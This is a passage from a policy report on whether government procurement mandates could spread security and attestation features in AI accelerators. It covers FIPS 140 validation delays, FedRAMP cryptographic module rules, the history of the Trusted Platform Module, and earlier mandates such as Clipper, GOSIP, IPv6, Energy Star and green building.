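The laboratory must pay NIST a cost-recovery fee before the review can start. In recent years the fee has been roughly $10,000 for a full submission. Laboratories also typically charge the vendor tens of thousands of dollars or more for testing. These charges can deter a small software company, but they matter much less to a chipmaker whose GPUs each sell for tens of thousands of dollars and which could lose far more from a year's delay.

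Small vendors can sometimes avoid the full process by reusing somebody else's validation. OpenSSL, for instance, lets other companies put their own names on a certificate for its unchanged module. But NIST requires a separate submission to add an operating environment that the laboratory didn't test.

### Validated or patched

A certificate applies to particular versions of a module. If a vendor fixes a flaw inside the boundary, the fixed version may need more testing before it counts as validated. Until then, customers have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a patched one without a certificate.

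*Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. That doesn't prove all 324 had known flaws, and some of the certificates may have been too recent for an update. In a comment on the post, Peter Hesse argued that vendors leave old code alone because changing it can be expensive and mean waiting a year or more.

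Hardware isolation still has benefits. The same post cites the hacking group Storm-0558, which obtained a Microsoft signing key that had leaked from an isolated environment and used it to break into customers' email. A key that cannot leave its hardware is much harder to steal this way. An accelerator's attestation key needs similar protection, because anyone who copied it could sign false reports.

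FedRAMP's January 2025 policy mostly favored patching over validation. It told cloud providers to get updates from either a "validated module stream", which contains only versions that have passed validation, or an "update stream", which contains the latest fixes whether or not they have passed. FedRAMP encouraged update streams, on the grounds that a known vulnerability can be a bigger risk than a missing certificate.

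The policy kept some pressure on providers to return for testing. Providers using update streams had to keep proof that new major versions went to NIST's programme within six months of release. Those using modules with no earlier validated version had to record a plan to replace them. FedRAMP also barred providers from using vague terms such as "FIPS compliant", which can make an untested product sound tested.

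### What FedRAMP requires now

FedRAMP relaxed the rule further when it designed 20x, its newer certification route. In *Using Cryptographic Modules*, written for the 20x pilot, it dropped the strict requirement for Moderate services, reasoning that not all federal data at that level is sensitive. The June 2026 rules apply the same idea to 20x and the older Rev5 route, and FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) sets a different duty for each class.

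| Class | Closest old level | Use of validated modules or their update streams |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Optional |
| B | Low | Optional |
| C | Moderate | Recommended |
| D | High | Required |

Providers must also document which cryptographic modules protect federal data and whether each is validated or comes from an update stream. They should set up agencies' accounts to use modules of either kind by default when they are available.

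These duties have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. They start on 1 January 2027 for services that already have a 20x certificate, with a grace period until the first independent assessment that begins after that date. Rev5 providers can adopt the rules early. The rules become mandatory for them on 1 January 2027, but FedRAMP gives existing Rev5 providers until 1 June 2027 to comply.

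Under a note of 5 October 2026, providers cannot count an algorithm as part of an update stream if the validated version didn't have it. A Class D provider could still take a security fix from OpenSSL before validation, but if the same update added ML-KEM, the provider could not count ML-KEM as validated.

On 14 October, FedRAMP opened RFC-0035, a request for comments on further updates to the module rules. Its changelog had listed no outcome by 16 November, so the June rules and the October note still apply for now.

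The softer treatment of Class C already affects AI companies. In November, the AI search company Perplexity received the first full 20x certificate in that class (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). The rules recommend that Class C providers use validated modules but don't require it. Agencies still have their own legal duty, so an agency putting sensitive data in a Class C service should check the provider's list of modules.

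In July there were still 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratories, and many providers could not get a FIPS 140-3 certificate before the September cut-off. FedRAMP (2026) let them move to a different module that already had a certificate, stay on the historical module, or switch early to the version awaiting approval. Providers that took either of the last two options had to record an open vulnerability. Congress had abolished waivers in 2002, but there were so few approved products that FedRAMP had to accept something close to a waiver.

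### Are any accelerators validated?

At least one AI chip, Nvidia's H100, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate (number 5446, Level 2), according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. Certificate 5445 dates from 28 July 2026 and 5461 from 5 August, so NIST almost certainly issued the H100's between those dates.

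The H100 reached the market in late 2022 and gained software support for confidential computing in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists it as in laboratory testing from 22 February 2024. The certificate came about 29 months later. By then Nvidia had released Blackwell and then Vera Rubin, so an agency that insisted on the newly validated GPU would have been buying a chip two generations old.

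Nvidia started earlier with its latest generation. Its module for Vera, the central processor that accompanies the Rubin GPUs, entered NIST's queue on 21 August 2026. It waited 26 days for a reviewer, compared with 329 for Amazon's Nitro module, and was still in review on 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Vera. It was missing from the public list on 30 November. NIST may have finished reviewing it, Nvidia may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine modules whose names NIST was withholding.

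Neither of NIST's November lists names a Blackwell or Rubin GPU, an AMD Instinct accelerator, a Google TPU or Amazon's Trainium. AMD's Versal ACAP is in testing, but it is a programmable chip from a different product line. Judging by their names, Google's and Amazon's hardware entries are mostly for networking, storage and key management. A module inside an accelerator could still be listed under an unfamiliar name.

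Apple submits every version of its cryptographic modules for validation, but the review can take longer than its yearly product cycle. It released its OS 26 operating systems in September 2025, and their modules were still under review at the end of November 2026, when the modules for OS 27 were already in a laboratory. If accelerator makers had the same experience, each chip would get its certificate after its successor went on sale.

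A mandate that accepted only finished certificates would therefore keep agencies from buying the newest accelerators, so they would look for exceptions. The drafters could instead let an agency buy a chip once its security module had reached NIST for validation, and require the supplier to obtain the certificate within, say, 18 months. They should not accept a listing among modules in laboratory testing as proof of progress, because NIST describes that list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it.

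Chipmakers could shorten the process by putting the root of trust in a small, separate block and keeping it unchanged for several chip generations. The laboratory would still have to consider the new chip around the block, but would not have to retest the block's cryptography from scratch. Firmware fixes could follow FedRAMP's model, where the vendor releases the fix immediately and submits major new versions for testing within six months.

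The module's boundary needs as much care as the timetable. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* describes some validated products in which U-Boot, a widely used program that starts up devices, checks the firmware before it runs but is outside the certified module. Researchers at the security firm Binarly, which Hurst advises, found flaws in how U-Boot handles firmware images before and during that check, although the cryptography was sound. An accelerator with the same design could have a valid certificate and still run altered firmware. The mandate should require the certified module to include the code that measures the firmware and signs the attestation report.

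Laboratories testing to FIPS 140 check whether a module protects its keys and uses approved algorithms correctly. They would not check whether a chip can show its location or count training operations, so those functions would need their own tests. The mandate should also require suppliers to ship accelerators with attestation switched on. If it required only support for attestation, a chipmaker could offer the equivalent of FIPS mode, which government customers would turn on and most others would not.

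## Did government purchasing put a security chip in every PC?

Government purchasing probably did not put a security chip in every PC. The chip, called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), gives a PC a root of trust and lets it attest. Most new business computers already had one when the Pentagon began requiring it in 2007. Home computers generally got one only after Microsoft made it a condition of Windows certification in 2016. Owners left most of the early chips unused, and outsiders still seldom rely on TPM attestations.

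### What the chip stores and measures

A TPM holds cryptographic keys and a record of the software that started the computer. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others are part of a larger chip or run as firmware in a protected area of the processor. Each has a permanent key that identifies it and a second key that encrypts the computer's other keys so that they can't be used on another machine.

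As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next one and sends the resulting hash to the TPM. The TPM combines this measurement with the value already in one of its registers, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new value = hash(old value + new measurement)

Software can add to a register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If an attacker has altered one program in the sequence, the final value will be wrong, and nothing that runs afterwards can correct it. However, the PC does the measuring. In *TCG Update for ISPAB*, a briefing for a federal advisory board, Wiseman (2004) stressed that the TPM cannot determine what the PC measured and cannot monitor or restart the PC.

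Disk encryption is the most familiar use. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) explains how it works in BitLocker, the encryption feature in Windows. BitLocker encrypts the drive's key with a key held in the TPM. The TPM releases the drive's key only if the registers have the expected values. A thief who moves the drive to another computer, or starts the original one with altered software, cannot read the data. But where the TPM is a separate chip, someone with the whole machine may be able to tap its wiring and copy the drive's key on its way to the processor. The NSA recommends adding a PIN.

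A TPM attests much as an Nvidia GPU does, by signing its register values. Disk encryption protects the owner without involving anyone else, whereas attestation is useful only if someone checks the result.

### From IBM's business PCs to Windows 11

IBM introduced the chips in business PCs in 1999. That year it joined Microsoft, Intel and others in an alliance to write a common specification, and in 2003 the new Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the work. According to Wiseman, by June 2004 IBM, HP and Fujitsu were selling PCs that followed version 1.1b of the specification, and the TCG had announced version 1.2.

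The market for computers with TPMs was growing quickly before any Pentagon-wide rule. The research firm IDC estimated that manufacturers shipped 8 million of them in 2004 and would ship 20 million in 2005, according to TechNewsWorld's *Computers with Security Chips Poised for Takeoff*. *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches* (Spooner, 2005) reported that by August 2005 Dell, HP, Lenovo, Toshiba, Fujitsu-Siemens and Gateway all sold computers with TPMs, but only in models for businesses.

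The US Army was the first military service to act. It bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPMs in March 2006, and that July it was about to require the chip in all its new computers, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). An Army technology official said the service was "pre-positioned with the hardware" but had not fully integrated it with software.

The rest of the Pentagon followed on 3 July 2007. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), a memo prompted by lost and stolen laptops, required every part of the department to buy new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld organisers with TPM 1.2 or later. Where the technology was available, anyone who bought a computer without it had to justify the purchase in writing.

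By then the chip was already common. The Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware* estimates that manufacturers had shipped over 70 million PCs with TPMs before Microsoft used the chip for BitLocker in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. In March 2008, the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the TPM as standard on new computer equipment "in most cases".

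The same document says the Pentagon was requiring the chip because future software would use it. BitLocker, the best-known program that used the chip, had not yet passed FIPS 140-2 validation, and the document told staff not to encrypt laptops with it.

Estimates from around 2011 put the number of TPMs shipped at between just over 300 million and more than 500 million. Route Fifty (2013) put the total at some 600 million, including those in phones and cars, but described government adoption as slow at best.

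In March 2014 the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014) replaced the memo's wording with a narrower but more practical rule. It required TPMs only where the department's technical security guides called for them, but suppliers now had to deliver the chip turned on and ready to set up. The NSA also had to work out how the department should use it.

Two years later, from 28 July 2016, Microsoft required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in every new model of Windows 10 PC and enable it by default, as its *TPM recommendations* sets out. Microsoft enforced this through its hardware certification programme. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* noted at the time that TPMs were already in many business PCs but were less common in consumer machines.

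Windows 11, released in October 2021, extended the requirement to existing computers, which needed TPM 2.0 to qualify for the upgrade. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) gave better default security as one reason for the new requirements. About 19% of professional PCs failed the TPM check in a survey by the software company Lansweeper, according to Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready*, though some of those may have had an older TPM or one that was switched off.

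The chip is now a mature product. ABI Research's *Stagnant Demand for Trusted Platform Modules in the PC Client Market* (2024) forecasts that shipments will grow 5% a year for five years to reach 199 million in 2028, which implies about 156 million in 2023.

### Was it the Pentagon, Microsoft or the price?

Falling cost made the early growth possible. An IBM director told TechNewsWorld that the company at first charged customers $50 for the chip, which cost IBM about half that. By 2005 the chip cost about a dollar, and IBM no longer charged for it. Manufacturers had also started building TPMs into network chips that a PC needed anyway. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because many consumer PCs still had no TPM a decade later.

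The timing weakens the case that the Pentagon's memo put TPMs in PCs, because eight months after the memo Pentagon staff described the chip as close to standard. The Army's 2006 purchases make it plausible that PC makers added the chip before the memo because they expected military demand, but the makers had already shipped millions of TPMs by the time of those purchases.

The Pentagon was also a small customer. In 2010 its deputy secretary, William Lynn, said it had seven million computing devices. If it replaced a quarter of them each year, it would buy about 1.75 million, which is under 1% of the roughly 270 million PCs sold worldwide in 2007. Its share of business PC sales would have been higher, and Dell or HP might have put a TPM in a whole product line to avoid making a separate military version.

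Microsoft influenced manufacturers well before it had a certification rule on the TPM. In 2005 a Gateway executive told Spooner that Vista's support for the TPM would help make the chip easier to use. He saw the difficulty of using it as the main obstacle in the consumer market. Microsoft's rule later covered home computers, which the Pentagon's rules had never done.

Comparing different kinds of computer helps to separate the two influences, because the Pentagon and Microsoft did not regulate the same machines.

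| Type of computer | Pentagon rule | Microsoft's 2016 rule | When a TPM became standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business PCs | From 2007 | Required | By about 2008, in most cases |
| Consumer PCs | None | Required | After 2016 |
| Servers | From 2007 | Optional for most | Still typically an extra in 2023 |

The server row is the strongest evidence against crediting the Pentagon with the chip's spread. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) warned officials that a server's TPM was typically an add-on they had to specify when ordering. The 2007 memo explicitly covered servers, but sixteen years of defence purchasing had not made the TPM standard in them.

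This comparison is imperfect because servers differ from PCs in other ways. Servers in a locked data centre need less protection against theft than laptops do, and large cloud companies design their own security chips. Microsoft also extended its certification rule to new server models in 2021, but many servers run Linux, so their makers need Microsoft's approval less.

Manufacturers most likely added the chip to business PCs because it was cheap, businesses wanted it and Windows was expected to support it, and then added it to other PCs because Microsoft required it. The Pentagon probably reinforced a decision that manufacturers had already made. Showing that it had a larger effect would require the manufacturers' internal records, or sales data showing which models gained a TPM after the Army's order and how many of those the military bought. Neither seems to be public.

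### Who controls a trusted computer?

The TPM was controversial long before it became common in PCs. In 2002 Microsoft described a project called Palladium, a protected part of Windows that would rely on a security chip. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, warned that media and computer companies were planning "to make your computer obey them instead of you."

His fear had a technical basis. A software company could lock documents so that only its own program opened them. A film company could ask a PC to attest to what software it was running, and refuse to send a film unless the PC was using an approved player. The owner could not fake the attestation, because the signing key never leaves the chip. A regulator would want the same property in a governed accelerator.

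The TCG responded with a policy that required owners to opt in before using the TPM and let them turn it off again. The group also said that digital rights management, the technology for restricting copying, was not one of its goals. Its marketing chair, Brian Berger, conceded to Spooner that a TPM could assist such a system but said it could not provide one alone.

The critics were right about what the technology made possible. Wiseman promised owners full control in the briefing but also suggested that network services could admit only computers with approved software. A section headed "Track, Trace, Kill" described how a stolen PC could be checked against a database when it went online and disabled the next time it started. This offers theft protection to owners who sign up for it, but it becomes a kill switch if someone else controls the database and the owner has no choice.

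Opt-in reduced the threat to owners but made the chip much less useful. The Trusted Computing Group's *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, an NSA paper from about 2011, reports that several large manufacturers shipped TPMs turned off, and that settings varied even within one company's range. Software developers could not count on a working chip, so they had little reason to write programs for it. The NSA concluded that the policy had "inadvertently hindered" the use of over 400 million TPMs.

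The US government wanted manufacturers to be able to ship the chip ready to use, so that nobody had to approve it at each machine. A TCG interface approved in 2011 allowed this. The Pentagon's 2014 instruction and Microsoft's 2016 rule then made it normal for the chip to be turned on.

By then the chip mostly did things that owners wanted, such as encrypting their drives and protecting their sign-in PINs. People complained about Windows 11 mainly because some working PCs could not upgrade to it. Even Stallman wrote in 2015 that the TPMs in PCs were not dangerous, because companies had failed to use them for copy control. He later changed his mind about TPM 2.0 because he thought it made remote attestation practical.

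A chipmaker could follow the same order with accelerators by starting with features that protect the customer. The TPM's history suggests that buyers will accept a chip that is on by default if it mainly serves their interests. That history provides much less evidence about whether they would accept features that report to a government, because the TPM was never required to do that.

### China's separate module

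China did not want its computers to depend on a foreign security standard. In 2007 its cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese encryption algorithms. China also restricted foreign encryption products, so international manufacturers often sold PCs there with a TCM or without a working TPM.

The two standards later became easier to reconcile. TPM 1.2 relied on the RSA and SHA-1 algorithms, while TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers support others, including China's. Microsoft said this might remove the need for special configurations in certain countries. Chinese companies such as Nationz make TPM 2.0 chips. Microsoft can also approve exceptions for some special-purpose and custom-ordered PCs.

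Flexible algorithms solved a compatibility problem, but they would not settle who verifies an accelerator. China developed its own module even though owners controlled their TPMs and no foreign government received the chips' reports. An accelerator that sent its location to the US Commerce Department would give Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to want a domestic alternative.

### Hundreds of millions of chips, few reports

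Most TPMs went unused for at least a decade. Around 2011, Steven Sprague of Wave Systems said the industry consensus was that owners were using no more than 1–2% of them, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. Nobody could count the active chips, so this is only a guess, and it comes from someone whose company sold TPM software. Sprague also said that most of the executives he met did not know their computers had TPMs.

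At an NSA conference on trusted computing in September 2011, a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did (Wilson, *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, 2011). In 2020 the Trusted Computing Group was still urging businesses to use the chips they had paid for (Global Security Mag, *“Use the security you already bought,” says Trusted Computing Group*, 2020).

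Windows now uses the TPM automatically for several features, so many more chips are active, but attestation to outsiders is still uncommon. In November 2024, 17 years after the Pentagon's memo, the NSA found that few vendors published the reference values needed to interpret a TPM's measurements. No finished product combined those values with device identity and attestation to control which computers could join a network. The NSA's own open-source tool could report changes to a computer but could not control its access to a network.

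The NSA also confirmed that a defence organisation could comply with the 2014 instruction just by buying computers with the required chips. It recommended further uses for the chips but did not require them, partly because some uses might stop staff from using their computers when they needed them for a mission. An agency running AI jobs would have the same worry about a GPU that failed its daily check.

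Some organisations do use TPM attestation. Microsoft built support for its Azure Attestation service into Windows 11, so an employer can check a laptop's state before letting it reach company data. The employer usually owns the laptop, so the owner is still doing the checking. Video games come closer to what Stallman feared, because a company that doesn't own the PC can block the player. Riot Games, for example, requires TPM 2.0 to play *Valorant* on Windows 11 as part of its defence against cheating.

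PC attestation is difficult partly because many companies contribute to the start-up sequence. The motherboard maker, the makers of add-in cards and Microsoft all supply code that the PC measures, and any of them can change the correct values with an update. Nvidia's GPUs avoid much of this because one company controls both the firmware and the reference values. A complete AI server is more like a PC, because it also has central processors and network cards.

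### Who could do for accelerators what Microsoft did for PCs?

Nvidia comes closest to the position Microsoft held in PCs. Microsoft made few PCs itself, but about nine in ten ran Windows, so it could get Dell, HP and their competitors to add a part by requiring it for certification. Nvidia has more direct control over its products because it supplies the GPU, its firmware and CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program the chip. It could include a governance mechanism in every new GPU and turn it on through an update. It can also require reporting, as it did when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies.

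Nvidia has less power over its customers than Microsoft had. Unlike a family buying a laptop, a cloud company ordering 100,000 GPUs can negotiate with its supplier. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, which a requirement set by Nvidia would not cover. The largest cloud companies therefore share the position that Microsoft held alone.

A bigger obstacle is that Nvidia has little commercial reason to add metering or operating licences. Microsoft wanted the TPM because it supported features that made Windows more attractive, and Nvidia has a similar reason to offer attestation. Export controls gave Nvidia a reason to verify chips' location abroad, but at home a purchasing mandate would have to supply the reason. The Pentagon's small share of PC sales suggests that this incentive could be weak.

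The main weakness of the 2007 memo was that it made agencies buy a chip without giving them a use for it. A mandate's drafters can still avoid this by requiring each agency's scheduling software to send work only to accelerators that have passed their latest daily check. The agency would then need a working verifier from the first day and would soon find out if the verifier failed.

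## How did other purchasing mandates fare, and has their effect on private buyers been measured?

Most of the other well-known mandates barely changed what private buyers chose. In the 1990s and 2000s, the US government tried to spread a telephone-encryption chip, a family of network protocols and a new version of the Internet Protocol by buying them. Hardly anyone else bought the chip, the protocols lost to a rival, and agencies bought equipment for the new Internet Protocol years before most agencies used it. Energy Star computers, which agencies had to buy from 1993, became normal, but manufacturers had other reasons to make them.

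Economists have measured substantial effects on private markets in at least two cases. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) found that private developers registered more green buildings in Californian cities whose governments had to build green. *Building Out Alternative Fuel Retail Infrastructure* (Corts, 2010) found that government purchases of cars able to run on ethanol led more filling stations to sell it.

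### A phone chip with a key for the police

In the early 1990s AT&T developed the TSD-3600, a fairly cheap device that encrypted telephone calls and would have defeated an ordinary wiretap. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative, an encryption chip called Clipper. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) recounts that the government hoped manufacturers would build the chip into commercial devices, and that AT&T agreed to put it in the TSD-3600.

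The NSA designed Clipper to encrypt calls strongly but still let police decrypt them. Each chip contained a secret key, and NIST and the Treasury each kept half of a copy. During a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key with its secret key and sent the result along with the chip's serial number. Police with authority for a wiretap could use the serial number to get both halves of the secret key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

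Private companies didn't have to use the Clipper chip. MIT CSAIL's lecture slide *Clipper* describes the policy as "voluntary" but notes that the government would buy only Clipper phones. In the public consultation, about 300 letters opposed the standard and two supported it. The Secretary of Commerce approved it anyway, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

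The government also offered companies an incentive to use Clipper. Export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies could not normally sell it abroad. But they would be free to export products with Clipper, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

The FBI bought about 9,000 Clipper devices to get the market started, but that was not enough to create a private market. According to Crypto Museum, the TSD-3600 was the only telephone encryptor that used the chip. The chip was expensive because it had to be tamper-proof to keep the NSA's encryption method secret. Clipper phones also could not make encrypted calls to other makes of secure phone. Anyone who wanted privacy could use free software such as PGP, which gave the government no key.

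In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, also showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the police out. The receiving chip tested the key information with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A modified device could generate false key information at random until one version passed, then use it for the call. The police would have intercepted a false serial number and a key that could not decrypt the call. NIST formally withdrew the standard in 2015, long after the government had abandoned it.

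### Agencies bought one network and ran another

In the 1980s, computers from different makers often could not exchange data because they used different protocols. An international project called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) set out to write a common set. In 1988, the US government adopted some of the OSI protocols as the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought network products and services.

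One aim of the rule was to stimulate commercial OSI products, according to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991). *GOSIP Overview*, written after the rule took effect, describes GOSIP as compulsory for all purchases of new networking products and services. On paper, the rule therefore guaranteed substantial demand for GOSIP products.

But the rule applied only to what agencies bought, not what they ran. It also let them buy other protocols alongside GOSIP "for the indefinite future". An agency could order OSI software, leave it unused, and connect its computers with TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet. Many network administrators did this, according to a history quoted in Malis (2022), *GOSIP & compliance*, an email exchange between network engineers. Malis recalls writing a plan to move a military network from TCP/IP to OSI, and is sure it "just went on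 a shelf somewhere".

Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, noted that TCP/IP use had kept growing despite the rule. In May 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). A year later, NIST's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)* (1995) removed the duty to specify GOSIP, which had lasted less than five years.

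OSI had problems that stricter enforcement would not have solved. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, blames these on its open, formal design process, in which computer companies, telephone monopolies and governments all had a say. When computer and telecoms engineers could not agree on how a network should carry data, the committees included both designs, which made the standard larger and more complicated. The government's purchasing rule was meant to replace the TCP/IP protocols with OSI, but the Defense Department was also paying researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix.

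An earlier order to use TCP/IP had worked. On 1 January 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. ARPA could enforce the change because it ran the network, and a contractor who ignored the order would have lost its connection immediately.

### IPv6 deadlines that agencies met without using IPv6

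Every device on the internet needs an address. The older Internet Protocol, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few, and its successor, IPv6, allows vastly more. A device that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, so organisations usually run both for years, an arrangement called dual stack.

In August 2005, OMB, the White House budget office, set the first deadline for moving to IPv6. Evans (2005), in *Transition Planning for Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, told agencies that their network backbones "must be using IPv6" by June 2008. Until then, they had to buy compatible hardware or get their chief information officer's written approval for an exception, according to Route Fifty's *OMB details milestones to move to IPv6* (2005).

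*OMB* (Fischer, 2005), a message to a network operators' mailing list, quotes a former government employee on such mandates: "We waivered or ignored every one." In reply, Fischer recalled the OSI rule.

This time agencies complied, but the government had made compliance easy. Under OMB's guidance, *IPv6 FAQs*, an agency had to show that its backbone could carry IPv6 traffic to and from its local networks and the outside world. Most other equipment did not have to be ready, so an agency could pass the test and keep using IPv4 for everything. In 2008 Evans told IT World Canada that no agency had asked for an extension. InternetNews' *What's Next for IPv6 in the U.S.?* pointed out that this did not mean agencies had begun to use IPv6.

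Later rules also required agencies to use IPv6. A 2010 memo required them to "operationally use" it on internal systems that communicate with public servers by the end of fiscal 2014 (eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies*). A clause on buying IPv6 products was added to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Then OMB's *M-21-07* (2020) required agencies to enable IPv6 on every new networked system when they deployed it, starting no later than fiscal 2023, and to run at least 80% of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by fiscal 2025.

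Progress towards that target was very slow. *HEPiX WG Update* (DeMar and Buraglio, 2022) reports that in October 2022 the Energy Department led the agencies that had reported, with about 1.2% of its equipment on IPv6 alone, while the next department had less than 0.01%. Other departments were further ahead in running both protocols, known as dual stack. Five years after the memo, HSToday's opinion article *If Not Now, When?* was still urging agencies to give up dual stack.

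In a 2020 draft of the memo, OMB called the federal effort a "vital catalyst" for commercial development and adoption. The effort may well have helped development, since router makers had to offer IPv6 to keep federal customers. The evidence that it increased adoption is much weaker. In Russell's timeline, IPv6 carried about 1% of global internet traffic in 2013, five years after the first federal deadline. Much of the growth since then has come from mobile operators and other companies that were short of IPv4 addresses and would have needed IPv6 whatever the government bought.

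### Energy Star, the apparent success

On 21 April 1993, five days after the Clipper announcement, President Clinton ordered agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star standard of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To qualify, a computer had to switch to a sleep mode that used 30 watts or less when nobody was using it. Agencies had six months to comply and could make exceptions for cost, availability or performance.

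The order also required suppliers to ship the equipment with the sleep feature switched on. The Pentagon's TPM rule added a similar requirement only in 2014. By the end of the 1990s, according to the EPA, most new PCs and nearly all new monitors and printers qualified for the label.

The power-saving feature would probably have spread without the order, though perhaps more slowly. The EPA had launched the programme in June 1992, and several large manufacturers had joined before agencies had to buy anything. Laptops already used the technology to save their batteries, so adding it to desktop computers cost little. Private buyers also saved on electricity.

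The order's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to the whole federal government at once and manufacturers sold the same models nationwide, leaving no comparable group of buyers or products unaffected. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 article in which Siemens suggests, but does not measure, that the government's preference for Energy Star computers encouraged innovation in energy-efficient electronics. The timing supports, at most, the conclusion that the order gave manufacturers an extra reason to make every model compliant.

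Switching the feature on at the factory did not guarantee that it stayed on. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed offices after hours in the early 2000s and found that most desktop computers left on overnight were not in sleep mode, though monitors were much more likely to be.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel had a comparison group, which the Energy Star order lacked. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted some kind of green-building policy, and hundreds had not. Most of the policies required new city buildings to meet LEED, a rating system run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. In most of these cities the policies did not bind private developers, so any increase in private LEED projects would be spillover.

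A simple comparison would still have been misleading, because the cities with a policy were larger, richer, better educated and greener, and their developers might have chosen LEED anyway. The researchers matched each city with a policy to cities with a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, which they used as a sign of green tastes. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which the researchers had not used for matching. They left out the state's four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven cities that also regulated private buildings.

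They then estimated

private LEED registrations by 2008 = α + β × (years since the city adopted its policy) + controls

where β is the number of extra registrations for each year of the policy. It came to 2.1. The average city in the matched sample had 7.4 private registrations in total, so Simcoe and Toffel describe this as an increase of about 30%. City governments themselves registered 0.56 more buildings a year. Private developers therefore added nearly four LEED projects for each one that the government added.

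Simcoe and Toffel tested whether the pattern could have come from city officials favouring green projects when they issued permits, rather than from purchasing. They compared 80 cities that had no policy of their own but bordered a city that did with 291 matched cities. The neighbouring cities gained 0.15 more private registrations a year, or 12%. Their permit officials had no policy to promote, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result.

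Architects and contractors seem to have been the link between the cities. A LEED project needs some who know the standard, and they can become accredited by passing an exam. They have little reason to take it until clients want green buildings, while clients hesitate to order one until experts are available. A city that must build green gives the experts guaranteed work. Cities with a policy gained 9.2 more accredited professionals a year (22%) than their matches, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Neighbouring cities gained 0.7 more (10%).

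Simcoe and Toffel also tested two other explanations. If the policy had worked by making developers aware of LEED, its effect should have been greater in greener cities, where more people would want such buildings once they knew about them, but it was not. If it had worked by letting existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been greatest in small markets with little competition, but it was, if anything, larger in big cities.

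To check whether experts lead to green buildings, and not just the reverse, the researchers looked at policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. These policies could create experts who work across the region but were unlikely to influence local developers directly. They found that more experts led to more private projects, and that each private registration also produced about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

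The study has weaknesses. When the researchers compared each city with itself before and after the policy, they still found an increase in private registrations, but it was statistically significant only among the larger group of neighbours, not among the 26 cities. In those neighbouring cities, the number of accredited professionals was already growing unusually fast before the policies began. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. The study also counted registered buildings without measuring how much energy they saved.

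Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result to very different markets. Government paid for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. LEED was new, had no dominant rival, and benefited owners directly, because certified buildings earned 3–5% higher rents. A mandate could have a much smaller effect, or none, in a mature market where the government buys little and private customers gain little.

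### Government cars and ethanol pumps

Flex-fuel vehicles can run on ordinary petrol or on E85, a blend of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol. Drivers cannot use E85 if nobody nearby sells it, and filling stations will not install a pump for it if few cars can use it. Federal and state governments tried to solve this problem by requiring many government fleets to buy flex-fuel or other alternative-fuel vehicles.

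The economist Kenneth Corts studied 567 counties in six Midwestern states, which together had over 60% of the country's E85 stations at the end of 2007. His later summary, *Flex-Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*, reports that a county gained on average one more E85 station for every 100 to 170 government flex-fuel vehicles.

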